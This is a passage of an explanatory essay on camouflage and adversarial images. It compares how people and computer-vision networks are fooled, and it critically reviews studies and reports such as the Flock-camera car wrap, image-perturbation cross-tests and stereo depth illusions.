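A different kind of vision can sometimes help people see through camouflage. Galloway and colleagues describe experiments in which people with colour vision deficiency found camouflaged targets better than people with normal colour vision, because irrelevant colours distracted them less. But those targets were highly artificial. When people searched for camouflaged birds on a computer, those with normal colour vision did better overall.

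However, a network can use the signal only if it has learned that the signal marks the edge of an animal. Ordinary classifier training does little to teach this, because most of the training photographs show objects that people can easily see, and the network can label them using much stronger cues.

A strong reliance on texture could also make camouflage more effective. Background matching gives the animal the same texture as its surroundings, so an observer that relies on texture would label the whole picture "bark". The cat with elephant skin that ResNet-50 classified as an elephant is a rough example, because the same texture also covered the background.

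That comparison has limits, since later experiments suggested that such networks rely more on local structure than on texture as such. But local structure is no better than texture for finding a camouflaged animal, because a disruptive pattern is full of strong, misleading local edges, and an observer has to look beyond them to find the outline. The difficulty that vision-language models had with broken-up figures is consistent with this.

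So the claim is at best unproven, and for general models the evidence leans against it. A specialised detector may well use faint differences in texture to find an animal, but only after training on thousands of pictures in which people had marked the animal. A fair test would train networks only on ordinary photographs, then show both networks and people the same hidden animals for the same limited time, including animals whose position only the photographer knew.

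### Patterns that hide a car from software

Some patterns hide people or cars from detectors while making them more conspicuous to human observers. In 2019, engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium made a colourful printed patch that hid its wearer from a detector (World Economic Forum, *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI*, 2019). A printed shirt later fooled the detector YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames, compared with 18% for the previous best design.

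Such clothing is now on sale. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer wore garments from two companies in front of an off-the-shelf surveillance camera, which did not detect the reviewer as a person in any of them. A pair of reflective glasses defeated a phone's face recognition but did not stop the camera from sending a "human detected" alert. The test was small, with one reviewer and one camera, and a different detector might have responded differently.

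In the best-known recent example, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and had it driven past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. The test took place in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, with the video channel Donut Media. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reported that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, according to TechSpot.

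A fuller account in September described weaker results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Toyota was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera missed the car only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

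The pattern needed only a small effect to lower the camera's confidence from 90% to 75%. If that confidence is calculated from a logit in the usual way, the logit changed by ln 9 − ln 3, or about 1.1. The stickers that fooled LISA-CNN covered far less of the object, but they shifted the difference between two logits by at least 3.6 in a weak case.

It is also unclear whether the pattern caused the final miss, since a car without visible windows looks less like a car to anyone. To find out, the team would have needed to repeat the run with plain vinyl over the same areas, and Carscoops mentions no such control. The camera may also use other cues, such as the wheels and the car's heat.

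Swearingen ran about 31 million tests before wrapping the car. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tried, but that a pattern which beats one model often fails against others. The same failure to transfer limited the attacks on production cars.

The wrap does not hide the car or its number plate from people. Carscoops judged that the Toyota would be easy to pick out of a million cars, and the pattern leaves the plate uncovered because, as Bitdefender notes, obscuring it is illegal. The wrap's bold shapes look a little like disruptive colouring, but that works best when its contrasts stay within the range found in the background. Few streets contain anything like the wrap, so it makes the car's edge stand out more.

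### A missing outline and a misleading score

Camouflage in the strict sense mostly alters the visual cues that show where an object begins and ends. Background matching removes those cues, disruptive colouring adds false edges, and countershading removes the shading that would reveal a solid body. Masquerade instead leaves the boundary visible but gives the animal the shape of something else.

An adversarial patch leaves the object's boundary intact and adds evidence for a wrong label or, with a detector, lowers the score for the right one. A person can easily see the edges of the wrapped Toyota, which was moving when it passed the camera, and would find it just as quickly if it were parked. The moth, in contrast, becomes visible when it crawls because the movement reveals its outline.

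## Cross-tests: stimuli made to fool one observer, shown to the other

A wrapped car and a moth on bark are different objects in different scenes, so comparing them can't show how far human and machine vision share weaknesses. Several groups have made pictures to fool one kind of observer and shown the same pictures to the other. Most of these cross-tests show people pictures made to fool machines, because an experimenter can compute how each pixel affects a network's logits but can't do the same for a brain. Any such attack on a person is therefore a black-box attack, which relies on pictures that fool networks also fooling people.

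### A brief glimpse

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues designed image changes that fooled ten CNNs at once, to test whether they would also fool people. They put a filter in front of each CNN to imitate the eye's loss of detail away from the centre of gaze, so the attack could not depend on detail that people would miss. In the main test, each pixel could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and people could see the changes.

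Each picture spanned 14.2 degrees and appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of flashing noise. The 38 participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones or on control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same changes upside down. The control changes were just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and they altered fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that the attack had not used.

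In another condition, neither label was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the attacker's label significantly more often than half the time, the rate expected if the alteration had no effect. The changes therefore did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. But a person who must answer after a brief flash may rely on a very slight hint, so this result doesn't show that anyone saw a dog.

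The effect on mistakes was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that several of the same researchers ran with the same design and group sizes. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) for altered pictures than for the controls.

Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their pictures fooled only people who were short of time. But in a follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues, fifty people with no time limit still mislabelled 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The alterations were large and may have hidden parts of the animal that people needed to see, which would also explain some of the extra errors people made when they saw the pictures only briefly.

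### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes. They ran eight experiments, including the patch test described earlier, and let people look at each picture until they answered. Several of the other experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

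*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed that participants needed very few matches with the network to count toward the 88% figure. A person who guesses will match the network on one picture in 48 on average, so anyone who matched it on two or more counted as agreeing, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this rule, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half.

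Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the randomly chosen wrong answers with labels for similar-looking objects. For example, the network labels one fooling image, an orange curve, "volcano". Among random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests anything orange, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Over ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones. Guessing would give 25%. The network was over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available. With random alternatives, people had probably been ruling out labels that didn't fit, without recognising the object.

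This was a harsh test, because the researchers chose alternatives that, by eye, resembled the picture. That makes people less likely to agree with the network, whatever they perceive. But if changing the wrong answers can remove most of the agreement, the agreement can't be good evidence that people and networks recognise the same objects.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that their participants truly recognised most of the pictures. They also argued that people may fail to decipher very faint attacks because of the limits of the eye, in which case the failures would be little evidence of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that a single method had produced both pictures that people could match to the network's label and pictures that they couldn't. The eye's limits may explain why people ignore some attacks, but not those that change only an object's colour or pose,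 which anyone can see.

### A slight preference with unlimited time

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues made smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and set no time limit. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat.

In the most informative version, the photograph showed neither of the objects people were asked about. One copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, so they could not have been choosing just the sharper or cleaner copy. Across all sizes of change, they picked the copy that the networks predicted about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With changes of only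 2 steps, the figure was 52%. A network not used to make the changes picked the predicted copy 85.3% of the time.

With 389 participants, the effect is well established, but it doesn't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. People made few mistakes when they labelled single altered pictures, even at 16 steps. Someone can be certain that two pictures both show omelettes and still find one slightly more cat-like, and a forced choice records even a very weak preference as an answer. The alterations usually change the network's label for the whole picture, however.

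People seem to respond partly to contours in the altered images. Veerabadran and colleagues altered the same photographs towards the same label using either a transformer or a CNN, and people picked the transformer's version about 61% of the time. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with this (0.16). Elsayed and colleagues had also noticed informally that their attack strengthened some edges and broke up others, as well as changing texture.

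### Pictures made with robust networks

Changes designed with networks that are hard to fool had much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures 6 degrees across for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and had them choose from nine kinds of animal. The researchers designed the changes with versions of ResNet-50 and limited the total change to 30 (the square root of the summed squared changes).

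Image changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people. With changes designed using an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. In follow-up tests of the untargeted changes, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

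Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. But a change of 30, spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, shifts each one by about 20 brightness steps. The limit also allows stronger changes in fewer places. For example, every input in a square 35 pixels wide could change by half the brightness range, which leaves plenty of room to draw something.

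The changes made using the robust network seem to be an efficient way to draw the target animal. Mixing in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same limit, had no effect. But when the starting picture was random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, so the changes must contain something that looks like the target. It is therefore doubtful that these pictures fooled people at all, because the content of many of them may have changed.

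Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect with changes of at most 8 steps, which researchers usually assume are too small to change what people see. The attacks targeted a defence that combines predictions made at several resolutions. One attack changed the defence's answer from "house" to "road", and another changed it from "sea" to "mountain". A lecture audience, choosing from a short list, mostly gave the same wrong answers.

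This evidence is very limited. Fort showed two pictures, and the paper gives no vote counts and no answers for the unaltered versions. Fort had also helped design the defence and was responding to researchers who had reported breaking it with an attack that mistakenly exceeded the 8-step limit. But the observation fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues, since in both cases the attacks that affected people targeted unusually robust models.

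These percentages are hard to compare because the studies offered different numbers of answers. Suppose a person either knows the expected answer or guesses evenly among the options. If p is the share of expected answers and c is the share that guessing would give, the share of trials on which the person knew the answer is

s = (p − c) / (1 − c)

| Test | Options | Expected answer | Guessing | Beyond guessing (s) |
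|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone, fooling images | 2 | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| The same images | 48 | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Zhou and Firestone, patches | 2 | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Zhou and Firestone, altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, similar-looking labels | 4 | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, 2-step changes | 2 | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| A network on the same 2-step changes | 2 | 85% | 50% | 71% |
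| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted changes | 9 | 60% | 11% | 55% |

The last column falls from 48% with two labels to 8% with 48 labels. It would have stayed about the same if people had recognised the objects in the fooling images, so the drop supports the view that they were mostly eliminating unsuitable labels. Gaziv and colleagues' result is high even with nine options, so elimination is a much less likely explanation there.

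### Pictures that only the network recognises

Other cross-tests look for pictures that a network recognises but people don't. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues borrowed an idea from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical. They started with random noise and adjusted it until one layer of a network responded as it did to a photograph, for example of a bear. All later layers then responded the same way, so the network gave the picture the same label as the photograph.

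People sorted these pictures into 16 categories. They could usually recognise the object when the researchers had matched an early layer, but did little better than guessing when it was one of the last layers, where many of the pictures looked like noise. Recognition fell in this way for all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, including five trained on larger datasets.

A preference for texture does not explain the mismatch, because pictures made with networks trained on stylised images to rely less on texture were just as unrecognisable. Adversarial training helped, but people still found the pictures much harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not produce significantly more recognisable pictures. A network can therefore become harder to fool without its late layers ignoring the same differences that people ignore.

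Feather and colleagues also found that other networks couldn't recognise most of the pictures that people couldn't recognise. Much of the mismatch is therefore between one network and all other observers, human or machine. Nakkiran's adversarial examples similarly fooled one network and almost no others.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turned the usual attack around by looking for a large change that leaves the label alone:

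D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

where D is the distance between the original picture x and the altered one x′. On CIFAR-10, with changes averaging roughly 74 brightness steps per input, the attacked network still labelled every picture correctly. A second network, standing in for a person, was right only 48.5% of the time.

The difference is weaker evidence about people than it seems. The attacked network's perfect score is partly a result of selection, because Borji kept only altered pictures that the network still labelled correctly. The main comparison was with another network, and the test on people had five participants. Random noise of the same strength lowered the second network's accuracy further, to about 15%, so the attack left the object more recognisable than noise would have. On ImageNet photographs, a second network kept the right label for only about 10% of the altered pictures.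 Like most of the metamers, these pictures depend heavily on the network that produced them.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An attack looks for the pictures on which a network and a person differ most, so it can't show how much their mistakes differ in general. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared mistakes on photographs with ordinary distortions, such as blur and low contrast. A given strength of blur may be far harder for people than the same nominal strength of another distortion, so the researchers first put all 65 conditions on one scale of human difficulty:

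Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u

Here l_d and l_u are the average log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of a correct answer on distorted and undistorted pictures, and s_u is the spread of the undistorted values. If accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the log odds fall from 2.9 to 1.1, and with a spread of 0.5, Δ is about −3.7.

Where people did no better than guessing, they also agreed poorly with one another about which pictures were hard, so no model could be expected to match them there. At intermediate difficulty, no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by error consistency. Vision-language models came closest most consistently. On moderately distorted pictures, several models came near the human level on a different measure, how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label.

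The study's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether CNNs or vision transformers make more human-like mistakes. According to the abstract, CNNs' mistakes are more human-like on moderately distorted pictures and transformers' are on badly distorted ones. The introduction reports the reverse.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used an image generator to make handwritten digits near neural networks' boundary between two labels, such as digits that one network classified as a 3 and another as a 7. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four-fifths of people's answers were one of the two intended digits.

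Networks and people therefore put some of the boundaries between digits in similar places. But these pictures were designed to be ambiguous, and the generator had learned to draw natural-looking digits, which probably helped people read them as the researchers intended. The networks also predicted people's uncertainty badly at first. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and the variety of people's answers was only 0.08, but rose to 0.74 after the researchers retrained the network on human answers.

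### Stripes and trick art

Some pictures may trouble both people and machines because both face the same geometrical problem. A pair of cameras can measure distance much as two eyes do, by finding the same point in both views and measuring how far it has shifted:

distance = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, a surface 6 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels match just as well, and they correspond to 8 and 4.8 metres.

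The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, which was enough to trigger braking. Conventional matching software and neural networks both made this error, and ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause it without an attacker. The announcement gives no error rates.

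Repetition alone does not always fool a system that estimates depth. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated patterns confined to a patch. In one example, a system judged a patch with a simple repeated pattern to be 7.1 metres away when it was at 7 metres, perhaps because the surroundings helped the system find the right match. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the attack work, including on a commercial depth camera.

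People can make a similar matching error, known as the wallpaper illusion. If someone looks at a repeating pattern with their eyes aimed in front of the wall or behind it, each eye can settle on a different repeat, and the wall seems to move nearer or farther away. The ambiguity is the same as in the cameras. However, the Florida researchers and Xing and colleagues did not report showing their patterns to people, and people can also judge distance from familiar sizes and by moving their heads. The comparison therefore suggests that people and the cameras share this problem, but not that they are equally vulnerable to it.

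The reverse test used pictures designed to fool people. *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance* (Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori, 2024) found that illusions such as trick art caused errors in depth estimates from stereo cameras. In a simulator, such errors put a drone at risk of hitting an obstacle. But a picture may fool the two observers for different reasons. Trick art uses painted perspective and shading to give people a false impression of depth. A system that only matches points between two views doesn't use those cues, so repeated patterns or blank areas in the picture may have caused its errors.

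### Shared features or shared tasks?

The cross-test results may mean that people and networks respond to the same fragile features, though people respond far more weakly. Alternatively, the overlap may come from the tasks, which force people to give answers they would never give unprompted.

The second reading explains most of the agreement on fooling images. It can't explain the omelette experiment, in which only the question changed, not the pictures or the options. So at least a little of the signal in attacks on ordinary networks must affect people too.

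The largest effects on people, however, came from networks trained to ignore signals that a small change can reverse, so "fragile features" is a poor description of what affected people most. Gaziv and colleagues trained their most effective network against changes of up to 3, then allowed changes ten times as large in the pictures they showed people. The best explanation is that people and robust networks share many sturdy features, which a large enough change can still alter. Ordinary networks also use fragile features that affect people only slightly.

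Several differences in the tests make direct comparisons unfair:

- **Time.** A flash of 63 milliseconds followed by noise limits feedback in the brain, which makes people look more like a one-pass network than they are in daily life.
- **Resolution.** In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, the finest pattern in a picture had about 19 cycles per degree, which is hard to see in a fifth of a second. Some changes designed with ordinary networks may have failed because the eye never passed them on. The filter used by Elsayed and colleagues reduces this problem, but people in the online experiments used their own screens, whose apparent size the researchers could not fully control.
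- **Answer options.** A network may choose among 1,000 labels while a person chooses between two. Giving both the same short list, as Gaziv and colleagues did, is fairer.
- **Access.** People should be compared with a network that the attacker has not inspected, since the attacker can't inspect a brain either. By that standard, people in the study by Gaziv and colleagues needed changes about twice as strong as a second robust network did.

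Nearly all the changes that affected people in these tests covered the whole picture. The exception was Zhou and Firestone's patches, but in that test people were guessing a machine's answer. None of these studies asked people to read a road sign with stickers on it, so the evidence that people and machines share a small sensitivity applies to faint, widespread changes, not to the stop sign.
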